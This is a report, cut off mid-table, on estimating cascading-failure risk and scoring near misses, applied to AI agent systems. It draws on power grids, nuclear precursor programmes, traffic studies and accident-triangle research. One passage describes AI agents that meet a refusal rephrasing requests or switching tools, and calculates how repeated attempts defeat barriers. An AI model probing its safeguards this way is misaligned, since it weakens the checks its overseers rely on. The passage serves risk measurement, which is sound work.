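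In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008) applied the method to nine years of records from a grid with about 200 lines. They grouped outages by time alone. A gap of more than an hour started a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute started a new stage of the same cascade. Of 396 outages, 296 were initial and 100 came in later stages, so λ was about 0.25. Ren and Dobson claim only that a branching process can match the numbers, not that each outage caused the ones after it.

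One year of records, with about 25 cascades, gave an estimate of λ with a standard deviation of 0.14. If engineers already know how many lines tend to fail at the start, they can use that estimate to predict how often cascades will exceed five outages. The prediction is more precise than one based on counting those larger cascades directly for nine years, which strongly supports learning from small events.

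Ren and Dobson left out about 260 outages that occurred over two days because the records lacked exact times, so the data may be missing the worst episode of the period. Their test of fit also grouped all cascades of five or more outages together, so it could not check the largest ones separately. An error of 0.14 in λ matters more when λ is high. When λ is around 0.25, the average cascade could be between 1.1 and 1.6 failures, but when λ is around 0.85, it could be between 3.4 and 100.

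In a larger study, *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) found that λ rose as cascades progressed. They grouped 8,864 outages over ten years at a North American utility into 5,227 cascades. The overall λ was 0.29. The 6,254 initial outages led to 1,143 in the next stage, a rate of 0.18. The rate then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off at about 0.75.

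The overall figure of 0.29 comes mostly from short cascades, so it underestimates how often long ones occur. If λ had stayed at 0.29, about 14 outages would have occurred in the fifth stage after the initial one, and 0.03 in the tenth. The actual numbers were 95 and 31, and the longest cascade had 110 stages. When Dobson and Carreras let λ rise from stage to stage, the model matched the observed distribution of cascade sizes well. But they had estimated the rates from the same records, so the match does not show how well the model would predict the next ten years.

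The rise in λ has two likely explanations. Each outage may weaken the grid, as engineers have long assumed. Or the cascades that lasted may mostly have begun when the grid was already under strain, in which case their λ was high from the start. A company that runs AI agents could partly separate the two explanations by estimating λ for busy and quiet periods as well as for each stage.

Most of the short cascades didn't cut power to any customers, and Dobson and Carreras treat them as precursor data for blackouts. They also calculate that reducing λ in the early stages does more to prevent long cascades than reducing it later. Their model predicts how many lines will fail but not which ones, so it can't replace a study of particular weak points.

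### When spare capacity runs out

Suppose the bank has four payment agents that share the work equally, and an agent crashes if it receives more than 70 payments a minute. When one agent fails, the other three take over its share.

| Total payments a minute | Each of four agents | Each of three agents after a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40 | 53 | The three cope |
| 200 | 50 | 67 | The three cope |
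| 208 | 52 | 69 | The three cope |
| 212 | 53 | 71 | All four stop |

As long as there are no more than 210 payments a minute, one failure never causes another. The estimate of λ from the bank's records would therefore be 0, however many failures they contained, and the branching model would predict no cascades. With two more payments a minute, the same failure stops everything. The load on the remaining agents had already reached 69 out of a possible 70, so the bank could have seen the danger if it had recorded how close each failure came to the limit.

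Motter and Lai's *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* models this kind of failure in networks of thousands of nodes. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them, and a node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Each node can carry (1 + α) times its normal load, so α = 0.2 means 20% spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes, and any node that becomes overloaded fails too.

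The simulated networks had about 5,000 nodes, a few with many links and most with few. Removing a random node usually did little damage, even with modest spare capacity. But with 20% spare capacity (α = 0.2), removing a single node with a very high load disabled more than 3,000 others. When every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

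On a map of the western United States power grid, removing one high-load node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Real electricity does not follow the shortest route, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. But it shows why a long record of random failures can mislead, because nearly all of them will hit ordinary nodes and the record will contain almost no evidence about the few whose loss would be serious.

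The overloads may also occur far from the first failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used a similar model of the British high-voltage grid and found a large distance between the failed line and the lines it overloaded. An operator who inspected only the neighbouring lines would have concluded that the grid had absorbed the failure.

AI services could fail in the same way. Suppose many companies set their agents to switch to a second model provider whenever the first is down. This works well when one company at a time has trouble reaching the first provider. But if the first provider goes down completely, the second receives all their traffic at once and may fail too.

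### Networks that depend on each other

In the payment example, the danger came from shared load. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) describes a different way for small failures to mislead. Its model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, and each power station is paired with one computer. A node (a station or a computer) works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

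If some power stations fail, the computers that depend on them fail too. This may cut other computers off from the main body of their network, so these also stop, along with the power stations that depend on them. The damage passes back and forth between the two networks until nothing more fails. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such models, attributes the abrupt collapse of these systems to this feedback, whereas single networks break up gradually.

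The formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues show how large the difference is. The figures below are for very large networks with random links and an average of four links per node.

| Nodes initially lost | Nodes still working in a single network | Nodes still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

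After a loss of 20%, the interdependent networks look only slightly worse than a single one, so someone who had seen only losses up to that size would have little reason to expect a total collapse at 39%. A few very well-connected nodes make a single network more resistant to random failures, but they make interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a well-connected node may depend on a poorly connected partner.

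The model is more fragile than most real systems, since every node depends completely on one partner and has no backup. In smaller networks, the point of collapse also varies from case to case. Still, AI agents and cloud services could come to depend on each other in a similar way. Agents already run on the cloud, and if cloud companies hand repairs to agents, the cloud will depend on them too.

People who record how a cascade develops may still get some warning of these collapses. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) describes a cascade at the point of collapse as one that starts with each failed node causing one other failure on average (λ = 1). Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that the number of back-and-forth stages increases sharply as the networks approach this point. So if two cascades do the same damage, the one that takes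 more stages to stop is more worrying.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Many other systems also take longer to settle as they approach a tipping point, where a small change can push them into a different state. The usual name for this is critical slowing down. A simple model describes how far some quantity, such as the number of payments waiting at the bank, is from its normal level:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

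Here φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step. If 100 extra payments arrive, about 3 are still waiting after five steps when φ = 0.5, and about 59 when φ = 0.9. The queue recovers more slowly as φ approaches 1, and at φ = 1 it does not recover.

The bank doesn't have to wait for a large disturbance to notice the change, because small random ones also last longer and pile up. If the variance of x is steady at V, it must satisfy V = φ²V + (noise variance), so

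V = (noise variance)/(1 − φ²)

This is 1.3 times the noise variance at φ = 0.5, 5.3 times at φ = 0.9 and 50 times at φ = 0.99. Successive measurements also become more alike (rising autocorrelation). Both signs can appear while the average queue length is still normal and nothing has failed.

*Anticipating Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) collects tests of these signs from fields including ecology, climate science and medicine. Many tests found at least one sign before a sudden change, but others found none, and results for climate were mixed. According to the review, slowing down does not precede every sudden change and can have causes other than an approaching tipping point. A fall in temperature, for example, can slow a system's recovery without bringing it closer to collapse.

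The review also explains how repeated recoveries can mislead. In a network of similar, closely connected parts, healthy parts help damaged ones recover, until conditions become bad enough for all of them to fail together. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from one tropical storm after another, so people considered them highly resilient. Then, in the 1980s, a disease killed their sea urchins, and the reefs collapsed over a large area. A network of more varied and loosely connected parts tends to change gradually, because its parts fail at different levels of stress.

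It may therefore be more useful to record how long a system takes to recover than whether it recovers. Engineers have tested this on the blackout of 10 August 1996, which split the western North American grid into five parts and cut off power to 7.5 million customers. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating Dynamic Instability Risk by Measuring Critical Slowing Down*, scanned printed charts of the grid's frequency covering about ten minutes before the split. They found a statistically significant rise in autocorrelation but warned that this measure alone was not a perfect indicator.

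*Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth, 2012) returns to the same charts and shows that the variance had risen too. The researchers also simulated a small grid under increasing load, used 100 runs to build a formula for the time left before collapse, and tested it on 20 others. The formula predicted the time well, especially close to collapse. They report that a formula of this kind would have predicted the 1996 blackout about three minutes ahead. Three minutes might be enough for an automatic limit to act, but it leaves little time for people to find the cause.

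The choice of measurement also matters. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) examined three small grid models and reported slowing down in two. In the third, the autocorrelation of one quantity stayed constant as the load grew. Across the models, autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few of the quantities measured. The variance of voltages where customers draw power was a more reliable warning sign.

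### False alarms and missed collapses

A deeper problem with the 1996 test is that the researchers chose those ten minutes knowing that a blackout followed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show how this kind of choice can produce a false warning. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain level. Conditions never got worse, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect, but in 266 runs a series of chance losses wiped the population out.

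Boettiger and Hastings then found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance has to drift far from its normal size in a short time, and this drift looks like slowing down. Someone who studied only the collapses would conclude that the warning signs worked, even though the population had been no closer to a tipping point than before. To avoid this mistake, researchers also need to study periods in which no collapse occurred.

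A second study, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), measured how often such warnings are wrong. It used data from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. For each dataset, Boettiger and Hastings fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, simulated each model 500 times, and checked whether they could use rising variance to tell the two apart.

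| Data | Collapses detected with 5% false alarms | False alarms needed to detect 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 81% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 93% |

An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would also detect 5% of collapses, so rising variance was almost useless for two of the three data sets. A method that compared how well the two models fitted the data did better, detecting 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses at the same 5% false alarm rate. But it needs a reasonable model of how the system fails, and the glaciation record, where it did best, had far more data points than the other two.

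Even the best of the variance results would be hard to use in practice. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 periods, 10 of which lead to a collapse. An alarm that detects 25% of collapses and goes off in 5% of the other periods would be right two or three times and wrong about 50 times, so staff would soon learn to ignore it.

Some collapses give no such warning. A sudden outside shock or a run of bad luck can make a healthy system collapse. Conditions can also change too quickly for a gradual trend to appear. This matters for AI agents because a provider can replace the model behind thousands of them overnight. If the new model makes them much more likely to pass on errors, λ could jump from 0.5 to 1.2.

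### What researchers have measured in AI systems

The closest existing measurements to λ in multi-agent AI come from experiments with planted errors. For chains of agents, Xie and colleagues put the chance of passing on a false claim in one round at 0.92. If each agent had only one chance to pass the claim to the next, λ would be 0.92, and the claim would affect an average of 12.5 agents in a very long chain. With the 35% correction rate that Jamshidi and colleagues found for topics such as photosynthesis, the average would be fewer than three.

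Neither figure measures λ for a working system. The first comes from a claim that the researchers planted, and the second from agents that rewrote the same answer. λ should reflect the errors that agents actually make and everyone who relies on their output. Xie and colleagues also fitted their model to the average spread over many runs, which cannot show whether cascades are usually similar in size or mostly tiny with a few enormous ones.

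The usual estimate of λ can also mislead in small teams. If one error reaches all six agents in a team, five of the six failures came after the first, so the estimate is λ = 5/6, or 0.83. This suggests that the cascade would have died out by itself, but it stopped only because there were no more agents, and it might have continued in a larger system. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart unless they use larger teams or count only the first few stages.

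Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, adds up the effects of an error along paths of one step, two steps and so on, much as the branching model adds λ, λ² and λ³. But REPA tracks changes in content, not the number of failures. Because each run has a fixed number of steps, its sum always ends, so it has no threshold like λ = 1.

A company could estimate λ from its own logs if each agent recorded which earlier outputs it had used. Engineers could then trace failed tasks back to their origins and count how many were caused by other failures. They would sometimes be wrong, since even experts disagree about where an error began. If they misjudged 100 of the 1,000 failures in the earlier example, all in the same direction, λ could be between 0.5 and 0.7, and the average cascade could be between 2 and 3.3 failures. That is precise enough to tell a fairly safe system from one near the threshold, provided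 the log includes busy days.

To check whether recovery is slowing down, the company would need a quantity that fluctuates but normally returns to its usual level, such as the number of requests waiting for human approval. It would have to measure this many times during each recovery, and keep records of quiet periods to learn how often it gets false alarms. It could also pause one agent for a few seconds at different levels of traffic and time how long the queue takes to clear. This would measure recovery directly, but the engineers would have to keep the pause short enough not to start a cascade.

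## Measuring how close a near miss came

A company needs records of many failures to estimate λ, but it can learn from a single near miss by estimating the probability that the event would have ended in an accident, called its conditional accident probability. Nuclear regulators calculate this probability from the barriers that remained. Traffic researchers measure how close vehicles came to each other and extrapolate to estimate the chance of a collision. Developers of driverless cars simulate what would have happened if a human driver had not stepped in.

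### Counting the barriers that remained

An event tree is a diagram that starts with a fault and splits at each barrier, with one branch for success and one for failure. To score a near miss, an analyst locates it on the tree, treats every barrier that failed as certain to fail, and gives each remaining barrier, including the one that stopped the fault, its usual failure rate. If the remaining barriers fail independently, the conditional accident probability is the product of their failure rates.

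In the lamp shops' bad week, someone had switched off the check on forecasts and the spending cap was wrong, so only the bank's rule remained. Suppose each barrier in such a chain fails 5% of the time.

| Barriers remaining | Chance of an accident | Expected accidents from ten such events a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.25% | 0.025 |
| Three | 0.0125% | 0.00125 |

Ten events a year with one barrier remaining carry a 40% chance of at least one accident. It would take 4,000 events with three barriers remaining to produce the same expected number of accidents. The shops can also use the frequent, high-scoring events to check the 5% figure. If they had ten of these events a year for five years without an accident, they could suspect that the bank's rule was better than they thought, because the chance of such a run would be only about 8% if the 5% were right. The low scores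 are much harder to check, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the barriers fail independently. If a fifth of each barrier's failures came from a shared cause, an event with three barriers remaining would score about 1%, which is 80 times its score under that assumption.

Analysts can use the same tree to score a weakness that no fault has yet exposed. Suppose the forecasting agent makes two serious errors a year, and the shops discover that their spending cap has not worked for three months. They would expect half an error in that time. With two working barriers instead of three, the chance that an error leads to a bad payment rises from 0.0125% to 0.25%. The broken cap therefore added 0.5 × (0.25% − 0.0125%), or about 0.12 percentage points, to the chance of a bad payment over those three months.

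### The nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored events at nuclear power stations in this way since 1979, with damage to the reactor's core as the accident. In 1978, a committee reviewing the first large study of reactor risk urged the NRC to analyse possible precursors as they occurred.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two kinds of score. When something disturbs a reactor, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance of core damage given the disturbance and any equipment out of action. When equipment is faulty but nothing disturbs the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, as in the example of the spending cap. An event that scores at least one in a million is normally a precursor, and one that scores at least one in a thousand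 is a significant precursor.

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the previous test. If a second generator was in maintenance for five days of that month, the plant may have had neither during those days without anyone knowing. Analysts can miss such overlaps because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one component in a redundant set.

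The programme depends on a steady supply of reports. US law requires nuclear plants to report any failure of a safety function, and Sattison (2004) writes in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that compliance is virtually absolute because the NRC has inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports for 2024. Reviewers screened out 141 of them, then studied the other 24 more closely and identified nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection of a generator failure that the plant had not reported.

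For disturbances, the threshold can be higher than one in a million. NRC also calculates what each plant would score if it lost its normal means of removing heat and could not restore it, and ignores disturbances that score less. A transformer fire that shut down the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored six in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so NRC did not count the fire as a precursor. It did count a faulty relief valve at the South Texas plant, which had a provisional score of three in a million. The list of precursors can therefore leave out an event that came closer to core damage than some it includes.

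The scores vary so much that a count of near misses is a poor measure of risk. From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors, its lowest total for any ten-year period. According to Hunter, two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

It is difficult to tell whether the scores are right. The scores of the 41 significant precursors that NRC lists for 1969 to 1979 add up to about 1.0, so together these events should have produced about one core-damage accident. Most of that total comes from a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 (0.4) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 (0.3). There was one such accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, which the list leaves out because it did damage the core. This match is weak evidence that the scores are right, because one accident would not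 have been very surprising even if they were three times too high or too low. The scores of the significant precursors since 1979 add up to only about 0.06, so the absence of accidents among them is hardly a test.

The same problem arose when the programme's first study used scores to estimate an accident rate. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. According to the preface, a rough check suggested that the figure could be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high.

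The next study, of events in 1980 and 1981, gave 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison reports that the fall reflected more reliable systems, extra protection and less coupling between failures. But the NRC later changed its selection rules and risk models so often that he thinks nobody should infer an overall trend from the reports.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On the evening of 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve and cut off the water to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Coolant escaped, and the pressure fell by more than half in about 21 minutes. One gauge showed a high water level, and the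 operators interrupted the emergency pumps that were replacing the coolant. About 25 minutes into the event, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The event did no serious damage.

On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania faced a very similar sequence in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. They too interrupted the emergency pumps but did not close the second valve in time, and the core was severely damaged.

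Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the incident at Davis-Besse, but the President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island found that nobody had told other plants what operators should do in such an event. Davis-Besse had been running at 9% power, and more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" at full power.

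The NRC's programme, which began only after the Three Mile Island accident, gave the Davis-Besse event a score of one in a thousand, the lowest that counts as significant. Of the other 56 events on its list, 47 scored higher, even though Davis-Besse most resembled Three Mile Island.

A 1980 analysis by three fellows of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, helps explain why an event with such a modest score was so important. The fellows estimated that operators in the Davis-Besse situation would fail to close the second valve, the last barrier, only 0.1% of the time. At Three Mile Island the reactor was producing more heat, so the operators had less time, and the estimate was 12.5%, or 125 times as high. Scoring the event as it happened measures how close it came to an accident. To learn how dangerous the fault is, an analyst should also score it under the worst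 conditions in which the plant normally runs.

The fellows also estimated how often the whole Three Mile Island sequence should occur at a plant of this make by multiplying five numbers: three disturbances a year, a 3% chance that the relief valve sticks open, a 50% chance that it was in use (plants often kept it shut), a 2.7% chance that the operators interrupt the pumps, and a 12.5% chance that they fail to close the second valve.

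3 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.027 × 0.125 = 0.00015 a year

The last two numbers, 0.3³ = 0.027 and 0.5³ = 0.125, assume that three people must independently make the same mistake. The fellows acknowledged that in practice the shift supervisor makes the final decision, so only one person's judgement might count. In that case the chances are 0.3 and 0.5, and the result is about 0.007 a year, or 44 times higher. Électricité de France found an even larger effect for Three Mile Island, where its estimate rose from about 3 in 10 million to as much as 6 in 1,000 when it linked the failures through operator errors.

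An analyst trying to score Davis-Besse in 1977 would have had a worse problem, because the best available event trees came from the 1975 study of reactor risk, which had used another manufacturer's design. When the fellows traced the Davis-Besse event on the relevant tree, it followed a path that did not lead to core damage, because the tree left out the possibility that the relief valve would open and stick. An event tree gives no weight to paths it omits, so Sattison recommends treating a notable event that does not fit the tree as a sign that the tree may be inadequate.

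### Extrapolating from close encounters

In road traffic, researchers can directly measure how close two vehicles came to colliding. *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) uses the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and another vehicle reaching it. A gap of zero means contact. Other researchers use time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Researchers use both measures to try to estimate how often collisions should happen without waiting for them.

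Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, such as the highest flood in a century. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the values beyond a strict enough threshold follow a standard curve. If the threshold is a gap of one second, the chance that a gap below it falls short by at least y seconds is roughly

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how quickly closer encounters become rarer, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, no encounter can pass a certain limit.

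Suppose a camera at a junction records 200 gaps shorter than one second in a week, and σ is 0.1 seconds. Contact means a gap of zero, which is one second below the threshold, so y = 1.

| ξ | Chance that one of these encounters ends in contact | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.0045% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |

With 200 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so after a week of filming it is hard to tell a junction that never has collisions from one that has ten a year. A year of filming would reduce the error to about 0.01 and, with σ still at 0.1, narrow the estimate to between about 0.15 and 1.1 collisions a year. Rain, roadworks or a new signal timing during that year would add errors that the formula doesn't include.

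Road crashes, unlike core damage, are common enough to test the predictions, but data from a single junction provide only a weak test. Three crashes in five years are compatible with any true rate from about 0.1 to 1.8 a year, so a convincing comparison needs many junctions or many years.

The method also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for drivers who brake late, since braking even later would lead to contact. It is less plausible for drivers who fall asleep, because they do not brake at all. Even a large number of near misses between alert drivers would be little help in estimating how often drivers fall asleep.

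Most AI incidents offer no such measure of distance. A payment, for example, either goes through or does not. Extreme value theory could still help where agents share limited capacity. The bank could use past peaks in the load on its payment agents to estimate how often the load will exceed their limit, as long as the agents keep doing the same kind of work.

### Replaying the event without the rescue

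Test versions of driverless cars record their surroundings in detail, so engineers can use simulation to score a near miss. When a human driver takes over from the software, engineers can replay the recording with the software still in control. Waymo has done this to find out which takeovers prevented a collision. The method is called counterfactual simulation because it estimates what would have happened if one thing had been different.

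Suppose a test car is travelling at 15 metres a second when a van backs into the road 30 metres ahead. The human driver brakes at once, slowing by 6 metres a second every second, and stops after about 19 metres. In the replay, the software starts to brake one second later than the driver did. The car covers 15 metres before it begins to slow and hits the van at 6.7 metres a second, about 24 kilometres an hour. The replay measures how bad the accident would have been, which a count of barriers cannot do.

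But the replay assumed that the van stayed where it was. A real driver might have seen the car coming and pulled forward. If simulated van drivers get out of the way in 60% of runs, the chance of a collision is 40%, a figure that depends as much on the model of the van driver as on the car's software. The problem grows with the length of the replay, because the recording shows only how people reacted to a car that stopped in time.

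Engineers also can't use replay to study near misses that involved no takeover, such as when the software and the human driver both overlook a cyclist, who then swerves out of the way.

Replaying the event without the human driver assumes that one barrier has failed. That assumption is right for a car that will later carry passengers without a driver. To estimate how close the test itself came to a collision, the engineers should also account for how often the human would have reacted too late. If that is 5% of the time, a 40% chance of collision in the replay becomes a conditional accident probability of 2%.

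### Scoring an AI agent's near miss

AI agents are easier to replay than cars in one respect, because engineers can copy them into an isolated environment. The lamp shops could restore their purchasing agent to the moment before the bad order, remove the bank's rule and rerun the week 100 times. In some runs the agent might correct its mistake by canceling the order. But the shops would need a record of everything the agent had read. They would also need records from the software company and the bank, or they would have to guess how the other two agents would react.

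The logs must also record what people changed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, say that investigators need the agents' actions, changes to their tasks and permissions, and a record of the safeguards and approval routes in force. They caution that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough to trace an incident, especially when several agents are involved. Automatic logging will also miss some events worth scoring. In one study they cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

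Someone also has to list the barriers before the event. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that AI providers write a structured argument, before releasing an advanced system, that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security, and then report any event that weakens a claim in the argument. Such an argument comes close to a list of barriers. It also has an advantage over an event tree, because an event could undermine the overall conclusion without contradicting any of the detailed claims, which would reveal a path that nobody had listed. However, a claim such as "this system cannot help an amateur find security flaws" has no failure rate, so an analyst would learn that a barrier had weakened but not by how much.

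Failure rates are a particular problem with AI agents because an agent can look for gaps. Nuclear engineers can take a pump's failure rate from past tests because a pump does not search for ways around safeguards, but an agent that meets a refusal may rephrase its request or try another tool. If a barrier stops 95% of attempts, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. With 20 attempts at each of three such barriers, it would have about a 26% chance of getting through all three, compared with 0.0125% if it tried each barrier once.

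The log could still show that each barrier stopped 19 attempts out of 20. Engineers should therefore measure how often a barrier fails per task, using an agent that keeps trying, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. Some barriers will have no stable failure rate. For example, the bank's $100,000 limit for the lamp shops would always stop a single payment of $240,000 but never three payments of $80,000.

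## Do near misses predict serious accidents? The evidence

Many companies count their near misses without scoring each one, and expect serious accidents to become rarer when the count falls. This habit goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Later studies support the narrower idea that near misses can warn of accidents that happen in the same way, but that a total mixing different kinds of event is a poor guide to the most serious accidents.

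### Two claims in one triangle

Heinrich estimated from insurance claims that, of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Frank Bird later analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and arrived at 600 incidents without visible damage, 30 with property damage and 10 minor injuries for every serious injury. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes two separate claims that people have drawn from these figures. One is that minor and serious events occur in a stable ratio, and the other is that they have the same causes.

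An invented factory with two kinds of accident shows the difference:

| Kind of accident | Near misses a year | Serious accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trips on stairs | 1,000 | 1 |
| Contact with live wires | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,010 | 2 |

Near misses on the stairs have the same causes as serious falls there, and near misses with live wires have the same causes as serious accidents with them. Even so, the ratio of near misses to serious accidents changes with each repair. If the factory installs handrails and halves the trips, near misses fall by almost half but serious accidents by only a quarter. If it halves the contacts with live wires instead, serious accidents again fall by a quarter, but near misses fall by only 0.5%.

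The ratio of near misses to serious accidents can also stay constant because both increase with the number of hours people work, even if they have nothing else in common. A stable ratio would help the factory estimate how many serious accidents to expect. But only shared causes would give it a reason to think that fixing what leads to near misses will prevent serious accidents.

The ratios do not look stable. Wright notes that they differ between industries and kinds of work, and that railway maintenance workers tend either to escape unhurt or to die. In figures from oil companies, the correlation between deaths and injuries that kept people off work was 0.66. The correlation between those injuries and slightly milder ones, after which people returned to work on lighter duties, was only 0.27. Part of the mismatch arose because companies defined the categories differently.

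Heinrich's evidence for shared causes was weak. He sorted 50,000 accidents by cause, apparently by himself, allowed only one cause for each, and found a similar mix of causes at every level of severity. The 1980 edition of his book, with two co-authors, rejects the idea, citing figures in which handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities, while electricity accounted for almost no temporary disabilities but 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities.

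Wright objects that these are types of accident, not causes, since a worker can drop a load because of poor training, a broken hoist or haste. The objection is fair, but the figures still matter to anyone looking for warnings, because a company that mostly records strained backs will learn little from those records about its electrical hazards.

### Do minor and serious accidents have the same causes?

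Accident researchers call the second claim the common-cause hypothesis. (It is not about common-cause failures, despite the similar name.) Wright tested it on 240 incidents at one British railway company: 17 caused death or injury, 25 caused only damage, and 198 were near misses, many of them from a confidential reporting scheme for railway staff. Wright identified 750 contributing causes across these incidents, using a list of 21 possible causes such as lapses of attention and broken rules.

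Investigators found an average of 4.6 causes per injury accident and 2.9 per near miss, but this may only be because they look harder when someone has been hurt. Wright therefore compared the share of causes that each item on the list accounted for at each level of severity. Only three items differed significantly: mistakes in reasoning about an unfamiliar problem, poor training and poor procedures. All three made up a larger share of the causes of injuries than of near misses.

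Wright calls this qualified support for the hypothesis, which seems about right. With only 17 injury accidents, the test would more often than not have missed a real difference as large as a cause making up 20% of the total for injuries and 10% for near misses. The three exceptions may also have arisen because investigators asked more questions about training and procedures in formal inquiries. If the exceptions are real, near-miss reports contain too many routine slips and too few failures in unfamiliar situations.

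Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf published a test on British railways in 2004 and later used Dutch data. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), accidents and near misses had the same patterns of causes. Every Dutch event involved a train passing a signal at danger, and shared causes are more likely within one kind of event than across a whole industry.

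Some studies have reached the opposite conclusion. Salminen and colleagues compared 20 fatal accidents in southern Finland with 79 other serious accidents and found a significantly different mix of contributing factors. Organisational faults made up 11% of the factors in the fatal accidents and 7% in the others, while work habits made up 11% and 17% respectively. The study included some events that were only potentially serious, but it did not treat near misses as a separate group and compare them with accidents.

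Other studies cited on either side did not examine causes. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that deaths in Finnish construction rose after building activity fell, and inferred that fatal accidents have causes of their own. But they had only accident rates and economic figures. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery found that workers at a Shell site in Texas had been doing similar things before 408 major injuries and 6,435 minor ones. Handling materials, for example, preceded 26% of the major injuries and 21% of the minor ones. An activity is not a cause, however, so this does not support the hypothesis either.

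Andrew Hale, a safety researcher, proposed a compromise in which each kind of event has its own triangle and only some near misses could have become serious. A study of 371 blood transfusion events by Kaplan, Battles and Mercer fits this view. They found no significant difference in causes between harmful events and near misses that could have done similar harm. The causes did differ where the actual or potential result was no ill effect. But their test of significance was very strict, so they may have missed differences among the more serious events.

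Near misses can also mislead about which kind of accident is likely. Observers at one junction recorded 665 near collisions in three days, and very few involved left turns. Yet left turns were involved in 142 of the 378 crashes recorded over five years. Engineers who relied on the near misses would probably have spent their money on another part of the junction.

Comparing causes one at a time also doesn't show how they combine. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, frame the hypothesis as a claim about networks of contributing factors. This version is harder to meet, because two events can both involve poor training and a faulty alarm but differ in whether anyone had been trained well enough to cope with the alarm.

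### What near misses predicted in American mines

Researchers can also test whether places with more near misses later have more deaths, without considering causes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to estimate how each additional event at a mine in one year changed the odds of at least one death there the next year.

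| One more event of this kind | Odds multiplied by, each kind alone | Odds multiplied by, allowing for hours worked and the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
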